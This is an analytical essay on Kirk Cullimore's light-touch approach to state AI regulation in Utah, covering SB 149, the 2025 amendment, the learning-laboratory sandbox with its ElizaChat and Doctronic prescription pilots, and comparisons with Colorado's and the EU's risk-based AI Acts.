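# Kirk Cullimore's case for light-touch state regulation of AI

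## Utah's 2024 AI law and the reasons Cullimore gave for it

Kirk Cullimore is a Republican lawyer from Sandy, Utah, who has sat in the state Senate since 2019 and became its majority leader in January 2025. He was the chief sponsor of Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which the legislature passed in February 2024 as Senate Bill 149 (SB 149). The Act deals with generative AI, which produces text, sound or images that nobody scripted in advance, such as a chatbot's replies. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted it among the first state AI bills that year to cover private companies as well as government. The Act puts few duties on the companies that develop AI. Most of its rules apply to businesses that use chatbots with their customers. These businesses must disclose the chatbot in certain situations, and they are responsible for what it does under Utah's existing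 consumer law. The Act also created a state office to study AI and run a testing programme for companies. Cullimore calls this way of regulating a "light touch".

Daniel Woodruff (2026), in *Cullimore concedes Utah Senate race to Democrat*, reported that Cullimore conceded his seat to Shana Anderson on 6 November 2026, in an election in which Utah Republicans lost more than a dozen seats. Anderson's complaints to Woodruff about Cullimore concerned a union bill and a school voucher programme, not AI.

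### From a 2023 panel to a bill

Cullimore discussed AI regulation at a panel on 2 June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jefferson Moss, a Republican state representative who later sponsored SB 149 in the House, moderated the panel. Bridger Beal-Cvetko (2023), in *Utah lawmakers, tech leaders discuss potential regulation of artificial intelligence*, reported that Cullimore saw possible roles for government in protecting users' privacy and countering disinformation made with AI, but made clear that neither was yet a formal proposal. On privacy, he worried that people type personal details into an AI model without realising that the company can store and use them. Utah had several privacy laws but no comprehensive way to apply them to AI. He described a small startup whose model holds the data of hundreds of thousands of people, and asked, "how do you do privacy in that?"

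To counter disinformation, Cullimore wanted the state to set terms for checking where content came from and whether an AI had made it, perhaps with blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. He told FOX 13 News in *Utah starts crafting policies to regulate artificial intelligence* that the public should be able to "identify what is AI-generated versus what is authentic".

According to Beal-Cvetko, Cullimore said that day that the state did not want to stop the industry from growing but had to work out the guardrails, the rules that "companies have to play by". TechBuzz News' *Utah Policy Innovation Lab Explores AI Issues* (2023) attributes almost the same words to Chris Bramwell, the state's chief privacy officer. One of the two reports is probably wrong, so the remark is poor evidence of what Cullimore himself thought. Moss made much the same point to FOX 13 News, which suggests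 that the idea was common among the people planning the legislation.

That June, Cullimore and Moss also assembled a task force of legislative leaders, AI entrepreneurs, academics and officials, including Margaret Busse, who heads the Utah Department of Commerce. The group consulted experts in Utah and abroad and, according to TechBuzz News (2024), settled on three goals: fostering innovation, protecting citizens, and observing and learning. Cullimore's two topics from the panel fit only loosely under the second goal, and the bill that followed did little about either.

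### The February 2024 hearings

Cullimore, Busse and a policy adviser from her department presented SB 149 to the Senate Business and Labor Committee, of which Cullimore was a member, on 8 February 2024. Their slides, the Utah Legislature's *Utah's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), listed the aims of attracting innovative companies, demonstrating "collaborative regulation" and protecting consumers from deception, fraud and threats to their data. Beside these aims was the line "We can't regulate what we don't understand." Cullimore endorsed this argument by presenting it, though the wording may well be the department's.

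The bill points to a narrower and more defensible version of the line, which if taken literally would rule out most technology law, since legislators seldom understand a new product well when they first deal with it. Legislators already understood deception well, so they could apply the law on it to chatbots at once. They understood much less about subjects such as AI in mental health care, which they preferred to study first. This reasoning lacks a test for when the state has understood enough to act. The Act partly makes up for that by requiring the new office to report to a legislative committee every November with recommended legislation, and by setting the chapter that created the office to expire on 1 May 2025 unless legislators renewed it.

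At the House committee hearing on 20 February, Cullimore said that "government should have a light touch" and that "we want to encourage innovation in Utah", according to IAPP. IAPP understood from his remarks that the state had deliberately chosen a less stringent approach to avoid hindering innovation. This is more a preference than an argument. In the remarks IAPP reported, he did not cite any company that stricter rules had driven away or any product that they had delayed.

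Nobody at the hearings seems to have pressed Cullimore on this. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes Senate Business and Labor Standing Committee* (2024) record support from the Salt Lake Chamber, the hospital group Intermountain Health and three company heads, and a 6–0 vote. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2024) record six speakers in favour and a 7–0 vote. One speaker at each hearing took no recorded side. Neither set of minutes lists an opponent or a consumer group. David Barney, who spoke for the bill at both hearings, ran ElizaChat, a startup with a mental health chatbot for young people. ElizaChat became the first applicant to the Act's testing programme.

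The full Senate passed the bill 26–0 and the full House 73–0, and Governor Spencer Cox signed it on 13 March. According to the time stamps in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), the two chambers together spent less than twenty minutes on it on the floor. The unanimous votes show that the bill was easy to support, but they are weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound, because hardly anyone had to defend that reasoning.

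The legislature's own staff, however, foresaw a possible "medium increase in the regulatory burden" for residents or businesses. In their fiscal note on the bill, dated 30 January, they guessed that around 70 companies might each pay an $800 fine (Utah Legislature, 2024). Cullimore's bill was lighter than what other states were considering, but it still added regulation, because Utah had no AI law before then.

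### What the Act requires

The consumer rules are in a single section of the enrolled bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024). Under the first rule, a business that breaks any statute enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement, committed the act or helped with it. In the slides' example, a consultancy that uses AI to generate advertisements cannot blame the AI if they include a prohibited likeness of a famous person. Under a companion clause in the criminal code, a person can be guilty of a crime that he commits with the help of generative AI or intentionally prompts it to commit.

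It is hard to say how much the first rule changes. Brandon Reilly, a lawyer IAPP interviewed, thought the Act mainly clarified that existing law covers generative AI. But some of that law depends on what the business knew. Utah's list of deceptive practices, which SB 149 reprints, applies to a supplier who acts "knowingly or intentionally". If a shop's chatbot invents a discount, the shop can no longer argue in its defense that the AI did it, but it might still argue that it knew nothing about the discount. The Act does not settle whether that defense would work.

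The second rule is a disclosure duty, a legal requirement to tell people that they are dealing with AI. For most businesses, it applies only on request. Anyone who uses generative AI to interact with a person, in dealings that the division's statutes cover, must say so clearly if that person asks. In an example from the slides, a customer gets a text message with a financing offer from the outdoor retailer REI and wonders whether a human sent it. The AI must answer honestly if the customer asks, but REI doesn't have to disclose it otherwise.

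The Act sets a stricter duty for people in occupations that the Department of Commerce regulates and that require a state licence or certification. They must prominently disclose the AI whenever a client interacts with it "in the provision of regulated services", even if the client does not ask. They must do this aloud at the start of a conversation or in an electronic message before a written exchange. When they provide services through AI, they must still meet all the ordinary requirements of their occupation, including the licence or certification.

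The division's director can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation. The division can also go to court, where a judge may impose a fine of the same size, order the business to stop, or make it pay the money it earned to the people it injured. IAPP's summary also mentions a civil penalty of up to $5,000, but under the law's text that penalty applies only to someone who violates an administrative or court order.

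Nearly all of this falls on whoever puts the AI in front of a consumer. ALEC (2024), a conservative network of state legislators that based a model bill on the Act, praised it for placing responsibility there and not on the original developers of a general-purpose model. That is right in the usual case, but the Act covers anyone who "uses, prompts, or otherwise causes" generative AI to interact with a person, with no exemption for developers. An AI company that runs its own chatbot for the Utah public could fall under it like any other business.

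The Act did little about Cullimore's two concerns from 2023. Its disclosure duties help people know whether they are talking to an AI, but not whether a photograph or video found online is authentic. The Act made one change on privacy, which if anything loosened the law. It added synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records without containing personal data, to the data that Utah's privacy statute excludes from "personal data". Cullimore had said at the panel that synthetic data had policy implications. The bill did not address his question about the startup.

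### The lesson he drew from social media

The Monday after Cox signed the Act, Cullimore spoke at a University of Utah forum, which Beal-Cvetko (2024) reported on in *State leaders don't want to get 'behind the ball' on artificial intelligence*. Cullimore said that government always reacts to the private sector on technology, and that "that's actually a good thing". But he conceded that Utah "got behind the ball" on online privacy and social media, and that the result is "a problem in our society now". He saw the task as encouraging innovation while setting up proper regulation, so that AI would not repeat those problems.

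Social media is an odd example to use in favor of reacting late, because by Cullimore's own account reacting late did harm there. He knew the subject at first hand, having helped write Utah's rules to protect teenagers on social media. Those rules applied to the platforms themselves and arrived when the industry was already mature. Busse had made a similar point about personal data at the 2023 panel, saying it was in many ways too late to take back control from the big companies because data collection was "baked in" to how the industry worked. A legislator could reasonably conclude from this history that a product should be regulated before its business model is established, which is an argument for regulating early, and for regulating developers in particular.

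Cullimore answered that the state could start learning about AI early without restricting it right away. Under the Act, AI companies and the government would "link arms" to assess the risks, and legislators could act sooner than they had on social media because they would know more. His position is coherent, and there is another argument for it that he did not make at the forum. If legislators had regulated social media in its first years, they might easily have picked the wrong target.

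The difficulty is that harm takes a long time to appear. When the new office opened in July 2024, Cox said that society needs at least a decade to absorb what a new technology does, and he too used social media as his example. If the governor is right, an office that watches products in their first year or two could miss the slow damage Cullimore had in mind. Cullimore's comparison to social media is a good argument for acting early, but it gives no particular reason to think that a study office and a disclosure duty are enough. On balance, it seems to help advocates of early rules at least as much as it helps him.

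### The 2025 amendment

Within a year, Cullimore sought to narrow his own law. *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback 'onerous' AI regulation for these businesses*, by Shannon Sollitt, reports that he presented Senate Bill 226 (SB 226) to a Senate committee in February 2025. He said the first law was "a little broad" and too "onerous" for small businesses that handle no sensitive information, such as salons and barber shops. He still thought that "the consumer should know upfront" when the conversation concerns money, law or health. The 2024 law required most businesses to disclose their use of AI only when a customer asked, so Sollitt overstated it in writing that every business under the division had to tell customers.

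The committee approved the bill without opposition, as a House committee did in March, and Cox signed it later that month. Justine Gluck (2025), in *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, described it as one of two bills that year that narrowed the 2024 Act. The enrolled text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), kept the ban on blaming the AI word for word and left the fines as they were. It changed the disclosure duties in these ways:

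- The duty to answer on request now covers only consumer transactions, and only a "clear and unambiguous" question triggers it.
- Licensed providers owe a notice at the start only for a "high-risk" AI interaction. That means one that collects sensitive data, such as health, financial or biometric data, or one that gives personal advice a consumer could reasonably rely on for a significant decision, such as medical, legal, financial or mental health advice.
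- A business is safe from enforcement of the disclosure rules if its AI identifies itself clearly at the outset and throughout the conversation.

SB 226 also postponed the AI office's expiry to 1 July 2027. It made the law stricter in one respect, by making a breach of the disclosure rules a violation of the state's general ban on deceptive practices, which does not contain the words "knowingly or intentionally".

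Under the 2024 Act, a salon with a booking chatbot had to tell customers who asked that the chatbot was AI. It was unclear whether the salon also had to say so at the start. Utah licenses estheticians, so a salon that offers facials provides the services of a regulated occupation, but the text did not say whether "the provision of regulated services" includes booking a facial or begins with the appointment itself. A cautious owner would have put up a notice. Cullimore's complaint makes most sense if booking is included, because otherwise the salon only had to answer a question truthfully, which is hardly a burden.

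SB 226 lets the owner of a simple booking chatbot omit the notice at the start, because choosing an appointment time involves no sensitive data and no significant decision. The chatbot must still answer truthfully if a customer asks "am I talking to a real person or an AI?", but "who is this?" may not be a clear enough question to require this. If the chatbot asks about allergies before a skin treatment, it is arguably collecting health data. If it takes card details for a deposit, it may be collecting financial data, a term that the statute does not define. Collecting either kind of data would bring back the notice at the start for a licensed provider, and plenty of booking systems ask for one or the other.

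SB 226 changed almost nothing for a licensed therapist whose chatbot talks with clients about their anxiety. The 2024 Act required the therapist to disclose the AI before the first message, and SB 226 still does, because the chatbot collects health data and gives mental health advice. However, the 2024 duty fell on "a person" who provides regulated services, a term that in statutes normally includes companies, while the 2025 duty falls on "an individual". A company that offers a therapy chatbot with no licensed human behind it might therefore argue that SB 226 does not cover it. This gap matters less because Utah enacted a separate law on mental health chatbots in the same session.

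The original duty probably did not burden salons much. To comply, a salon had to add a line of text to a chat window, and SB 226's safe harbour protects businesses that show such a notice throughout the conversation. A salon owner who wants to be sure of complying therefore still has reason to post the notice that Cullimore wanted to spare her. Uncertainty about who had to comply was probably the larger burden, and SB 226 reduced it without removing it. Sollitt reported no estimate from Cullimore of what the 2024 rule had cost any business.

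## The learning laboratory and what it has taught Utah

Cullimore's promise that Utah could learn about AI early without restricting it depends on the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the 2024 Act created in the state's Department of Commerce. The office runs the learning laboratory, a programme that studies particular uses of AI and recommends laws on them. The office can also temporarily exempt a company from a state rule while the company tests a product under supervision. Such programmes are called regulatory sandboxes, and Utah had already opened one for financial technology in 2019.

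### How the programme works

The office first sets a learning agenda, a list of the areas of AI it intends to study. It consults companies, academics and state agencies about those areas, then reports its findings to legislators in its annual report.

A company that thinks a state rule is blocking its product can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office cannot grant one alone, because the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires the applicant to show that it has the skill and money to test the product, that the likely benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, that it has a plan to monitor those risks, and that the test is suitably small and short. The agreement can let the company use its product despite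 the rule, give it time to correct a violation before any penalty, or reduce its fines. In return, the company accepts limits on who can use the product, safeguards, disclosures to consumers, and reporting duties. All other laws still apply. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

Legislators revised the programme in 2026. An agreement still lasts 12 months at first, but the office can now extend it twice, up to three years in total. Legislators also created the joint interpretation agreement, in which the office and an agency clarify how an existing law applies to a company's AI. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024) had directed the office to "encourage development" of AI in Utah, and the new text directs it to "encourage responsible deployment". The revision dropped a sentence requiring the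 office to set benchmarks with participants, although the office must still report on outcomes every year.

The 2025 amendment set the programme to expire on 1 July 2027. Cullimore proposed the same date in a separate bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), which made no other change. If the date stands, legislators will have to decide in their 2027 session whether to keep the laboratory, and Cullimore will no longer be in the Senate to defend it.

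### From a chatbot study to HB 452

When the office opened in July 2024, Busse announced that it would study mental health first. Her department licenses therapists, and TechBuzz News reported that she wanted to know which of a chatbot's activities should require a licence and what protection the intimate details people type into it need. ElizaChat, the startup whose head had spoken in favour of Cullimore's bill, was making an app for schools to offer to teenagers, who could talk to it about relationships, emotions and personal goals.

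The legal risk for ElizaChat was that a supportive conversation with an unhappy teenager can turn into therapy, which requires a licence in Utah. The office and ElizaChat signed the programme's first mitigation agreement on 2 December 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the agreement gave the company 30 days to fix the problem if the app strayed into therapy. ElizaChat also needed a procedure for referring severe cases to trusted adults.

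Meanwhile, the office consulted hundreds of people who worked in AI, mental health or both for its study, according to *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (Cox and Busse, 2025). It recommended legal protection for developers who follow best practices, guidance for therapists who use AI, and stronger consumer protection, especially limits on selling users' data and on targeted advertising. These recommendations became House Bill 452 (HB 452), which Moss and Cullimore sponsored and the legislature passed unanimously in 2025. The law restricts what a mental health chatbot may do with personal information and requires it to disclose that it is AI. Pluribus News' *Q&A* with the office's director, Zach Boyd, described it as the nation's first law on mental health chatbots.

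HB 452 is the laboratory's clearest success, but the sandbox contributed little to it. The legislature met in January 2025, only weeks after ElizaChat signed its agreement, so legislators can hardly have learned much from the app's trial before they voted. They learned mostly from consultation, which does not require a state to relax any rules. The case supports Cullimore's belief in studying a subject before legislating on it, but it is weak evidence for granting companies regulatory relief.

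The laboratory also relies on companies with a stake in its advice. ElizaChat's chief executive, David Barney, said at the launch that the more his company told officials, the better its chance to "shape policy". The office then recommended legal protection for developers such as ElizaChat. Still, the industry did not get everything it wanted, because limits on data sales and advertising reduce the ways a chatbot company can make money.

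### The Doctronic prescription pilot

Doctronic, a New York company that wanted its AI to renew prescriptions, was a much harder test for the sandbox. The parties signed a 12-month contract in October 2025. According to Deseret News (2026), the service went live that December, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. A patient confirms his identity online, and the chatbot checks his prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about his health. It then recommends a renewal or passes him to a doctor. It can renew only existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days, from a list of about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It cannot change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids.

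Utah law limits prescribing to licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) commits the state's licensing division not to enforce that limit against Doctronic's prescription renewals. The division also agrees not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a clinician whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Patients keep their right to sue. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office assures patients that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals "are untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the agreement.

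The pilot has three phases. In phase one, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the review happens soon afterwards, and in phase three doctors check only a random sample. At first Doctronic could qualify for phase two after 250 prescriptions in total. The office later raised this to 250 in each group of medicines, and it must still approve each move to the next phase.

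In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report that, out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal in 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 65 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, on the rest. A second doctor usually thought the extra information unnecessary, which left about two renewals that neither doctor would approve on the information the AI had gathered. Doctors judged about nine of the 28 referrals overly cautious.

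These figures are encouraging but not enough to justify removing the doctor. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has started an independent review. According to the office's comparison of the two programmes, Legion Health, a later participant that renews psychiatric medicines, must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's first reviewers agreed with 91% of its recommendations. Counting the second opinions raises this to 97%, which would still fall just short of Legion's first threshold if both pilots measured agreement the same way.

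There is even less evidence of benefits. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that it did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits". It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock access and support in several languages, and planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

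Cullimore had promised more than this in a statement that TechBuzz News published in January 2026, saying that Utah was leading efforts to "lower prescription drug prices" through the sandbox. An online renewal might save a patient the cost of an appointment, but it does not change what the pharmacy charges for the drug. He also said that the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device", with automation supporting human judgment rather than replacing it. That fairly describes phase one, but in phase three the AI would renew most prescriptions without a doctor looking at them.

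### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal calls for a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and drug interactions. The American College of Physicians (ACP) made a similar point in its own letter, adding that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The board's members also resented learning of the pilot only after it had started. The board's head, Alan Smith, speaking for himself in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), summed up the state's message as "And no, you don't have a say in it."

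The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every refill, and pointed out that the board's role was advisory. This did not really address the board's worry about what would happen once doctors stopped reviewing every refill. A better answer is that the state can keep the pilot in phase one for as long as the results are poor. The strength of that answer depends on the quality of the benchmarks and the independence of whoever checks them.

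In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted much of the medical argument. It explained that Doctronic could see which drugs a pharmacy had dispensed, but not necessarily the patient's full medical record. The AI might therefore miss a recent kidney test or a note that a hospital had stopped the drug. The office acknowledged that such information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

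Even so, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or see a doctor by video. Its main reasons were that the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory tests, and that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with little information too. A requirement would also shut out some of the patients with the most to gain, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. This is a reasonable trade-off while a doctor checks each renewal. But the office relied on that check in its reasoning, so it would have to make the case again for phase two.

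In the memorandum, the office also responded to concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards about particular drugs. It proposed extra screening for patients on blood thinners and the removal of flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, which has since come off the list.

Another concern was who pays if the AI makes a mistake. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But TechTarget reported that she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The office's own review supported her concern, since Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May,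 about five months after the service went live, the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure against it or be able to cover it themselves.

The office has since formed a working group with the medical board, which comments on new proposals before the state approves them. Outside scrutiny made the pilot safer, and the state should have sought it before the launch. State oversight matters more because the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

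### Whether clear rules encourage innovation

In December 2025 Cullimore drew a general argument from the laboratory's study of therapy chatbots. He said that state rules encourage companies to develop and use AI because "they have the confidence that they're operating within appropriate boundaries", and concluded that regulating the uses of AI "will actually encourage innovation" (Cabrera, 2025, *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations*).

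This argument is stronger than the bare preference for a light touch that he expressed in 2024, because it explains how regulation could help. A company that cannot tell whether its chatbot is practising therapy without a licence may delay the product or leave the state. A clear rule removes that doubt, and the company may come out ahead even after the costs of compliance. Barney's enthusiasm for working with the state fits this account, as does the developer support for HB 452 that Cox and Busse reported. But companies can welcome a law without building more because of it. Better evidence would compare the number of mental health chatbots on offer in Utah before and after the law with the numbers in a similar state without one.

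The argument also gives only limited support to light-touch regulation, because clear rules on how companies build AI could give them confidence too. Cullimore needs another reason to limit rules to the uses of AI, such as that rules on development cost more or are harder to write clearly.

In April 2026 he said, according to Deseret News, that the prescription agreement had attracted an influx of businesses wanting to operate in Utah. Some evidence supports this. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox". The office had agreements with ElizaChat, Doctronic and the dental company Dentacor by January 2026. By October it had added at least four more companies: Legion Health and August AI for prescription refills, Nolla Health for acne treatment and Expect Fitness for physical therapy. Utah News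 Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) also reported contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health.

Interest in the programme grew after the Doctronic agreement, but it is less clear how many businesses came to Utah because of it. The newspaper printed no figure from Cullimore, and the two health systems were already in the state. Intermountain had spoken in favour of his bill in 2024. AI also became more capable over the same period, which would have brought more medical companies to regulators anyway.

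A deeper problem with using Doctronic to support the argument about clear rules is that the company came to Utah for permission to do something the law did not allow. HB 452 gave companies new rules to follow, while the Doctronic agreement suspended old ones. Both may encourage innovation, but companies' interest in exemptions is not evidence that they also like regulation. The joint interpretation agreements of 2026 would be a better test of Cullimore's argument, because they offer a company certainty about the law without waiving it.

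### Utah as a model for other states

"Laboratory" also has another meaning in debates about state law. In 1932, Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try a policy without risk to the rest of the country. Representative Doug Fiefia drew on this idea in December 2025, when he objected to President Trump's attempt to override state AI laws. He told Cabrera that states must remain "laboratories of democracy" because they are closer to the ground and can adjust quickly.

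Utah's learning laboratory tests products, whereas Brandeis described a state as a laboratory that tests a law, so that other states can compare the results with their own. Cullimore has shown most interest in having others adopt Utah's law. At the 2023 panel he said states like Utah could set models that become "ubiquitous". On 2 April 2026 he attended a meeting where state leaders asked Utah's members of Congress to bring the sandbox to Washington. He told Deseret News that with some coordination on health care, the state's work "could be even more effective".

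He has been less welcoming of other states' experiments. In the December interview he criticised California, Colorado and New York for trying to regulate AI models themselves. But if every state followed Utah, nobody could find out whether Utah's approach works better than the alternatives.

It is hard to measure how far others have copied Utah. TechBuzz News listed Arizona, Texas and Wyoming as states experimenting with AI sandboxes, while the law firm Hooper Lundy named Texas, Arizona and Delaware. *Testing the Future of AI*, from the law firm Manatt, counted three states with such programmes in law, including Utah, and noted that some of these "sandboxes" are really regulatory relief programmes, which let companies operate in the real world rather than in a controlled setting. A similar programme is not necessarily a copy, since sandboxes existed well before Utah's Act. ALEC's model bill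 is definitely a copy, but it has no legal force until a legislature enacts it.

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let the White House's science and technology office waive federal regulations for AI developers. Chris Koopman, head of the Utah-based Abundance Institute, told Deseret News that this was "definitely a Utah model", but the federal version is much looser. According to Hooper Lundy, its waivers could last up to ten years, while Utah requires a company to return to the ordinary rules after at most three.

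## The contrast with the Colorado and EU AI Acts

Colorado and the European Union passed AI laws within a few months of Utah's. Both chose risk-based regulation, which sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones before any harm occurs. Cullimore has criticised Colorado's law but does not seem to have commented publicly on the EU's. Others have compared Utah with Europe. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*, an opinion piece supporting a 2026 Utah bill, advises conservatives to be sceptical of AI rules from "Europe and deep-blue states".

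### Rules on development and rules on use

Cullimore's criticism rests on a distinction he drew in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. KSL's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws* reports him saying that the ban's supporters wanted to stop "foundational regulations", which restrict the kind of technology AI companies can develop. He argued that Utah's laws did not do this, but that the ban was worded so broadly that it might block them too. He thought it would be appropriate for Congress to put conditions on foundational regulation alone.

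In his December 2025 interview with Cabrera, Cullimore applied the distinction to California, Colorado and New York. He said their plans to "regulate the models of AI" could stifle entrepreneurship and innovation. He added that the states were "imposing values that don't necessarily represent all Americans" on the baseline models, and referred to Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". He argued that states should instead regulate AI where their citizens interact with it.

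His argument about clear rules gave no good reason for the distinction, but the remark about values suggests one. A company usually sells the same model in every state, so a Colorado rule on how to build it could affect people in Utah, who have no vote in Colorado. By contrast, a rule on what a Denver lender may do with the model mostly affects Coloradans.

Cullimore's description fits California and New York better than Colorado, which had a different kind of law. By December 2025, California had enacted safety rules for developers of the most capable models, and New York's legislature had passed a similar bill.

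### What Colorado regulated

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied most of its duties to high-risk AI systems, which it defined as those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The same model could therefore be high-risk at a mortgage company and largely unregulated in a video game. A general-purpose chatbot was not high-risk unless someone used it for such a decision. The Act let companies research and test AI before putting it on the market, and it did not forbid anyone from building a model.

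Even so, the Colorado act required the developer of a high-risk system to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The developer had to give its customers a summary of the training data and explain how it had checked that data for bias and tested the system before sale. If it learned that the system had probably discriminated against people, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers. These duties would have changed how companies built their products, because developers would have had to run the tests they were required to describe.

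Cullimore is therefore partly right about the developers' duties. But the Act put at least as many duties on deployers, the businesses that use a high-risk system to make decisions about consumers, and those duties are rules on use by any ordinary reading. Another section, which resembled Utah's law, required companies to tell consumers, without being asked, when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious.

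The charge about values is harder to judge. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so it took most of its values from existing discrimination law. Two features were more contentious. The Act covered unintentional disparities by including "impact", as when a formula that treats everyone alike refuses one ethnic group more often. It also exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

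Elon Musk's company xAI attacked the law on similar grounds when it sued Colorado in April 2026. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), xAI called the Act an effort to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case two weeks later. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities while allowing some discrimination in the name of diversity.

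Americans disagree about both features, so Cullimore has a point, but his objection applies to a few words in the Act, not to risk-based regulation itself. Colorado could have removed the exemption and limited the definition to intentional discrimination while still requiring companies to assess their systems and explain their decisions.

### One loan application under three laws

Suppose a non-bank online lender buys a system that scores loan applicants. The system confuses one applicant's debts with those of another woman of the same name and gives the applicant a low score, and the lender refuses her the loan.

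Utah's AI Policy Act probably does not apply to the score. The Utah Legislature's slides define generative AI as a system that, among other things, "interacts with a person using text, audio, or visual communication". The scoring system passes a number to the lender's software and never interacts with the applicant. The lender therefore has no duty under the Act before it refuses her, and the Act's ban on blaming the AI does not cover the score either. If the lender also takes applications through a chatbot, Utah's disclosure rules apply only to the chatbot.

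Federal law still gives the applicant some protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate and entitles her to the reasons for the refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute an error in her credit file, though this may not help if the mistake arose inside the scoring system. Both laws apply in every state, so Colorado's Act would have added to them.

Under that Act, the lender would have had to run a programme to manage the risk of discrimination, assess the system's impact at least once a year, and tell the applicant before the decision that it was using AI. A lender with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment under certain conditions. After refusing her, the lender would have had to tell her the main reasons, including how the system contributed and what data it used. She could have corrected the debts and appealed,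 to a human if that was technically feasible. But she could not have sued under the Act, which only the attorney general could enforce.

A bank in the lender's place could have avoided all of this if its regulators already examined its AI under rules at least as strict.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires the developer to manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the training data for errors and bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that humans can oversee it. The developer must certify that the system meets these requirements and register it before sale. Before first using the system, the lender must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. The lender must also assign trained staff to oversee the system and tell applicants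 about it. A refused applicant can demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision and complain to a national authority. If no human took part in the refusal, EU data protection law generally lets the applicant contest it and have a person review it. A company that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

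Cullimore's term "foundational regulation" fits the EU Act much better than Colorado's, because the EU Act sets requirements for the design of the system itself. It also regulates general-purpose models directly. Gross reported in *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers* that developers of these models must provide technical documentation and summaries of their training data.

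The example also shows that "light" and "heavy" are misleading labels for Utah's law and Colorado's. Utah legislated mainly against deception by chatbots, and Colorado mainly against discrimination by systems that make decisions. Utah's AI law does not cover loan scoring, and ALEC praises the state for not "attempting to regulate 'algorithmic bias'". But on Cullimore's own principle, scoring a loan applicant is plainly a use of AI with a consumer, and he has given no reason why a state should leave it unregulated.

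### The case for acting before harm

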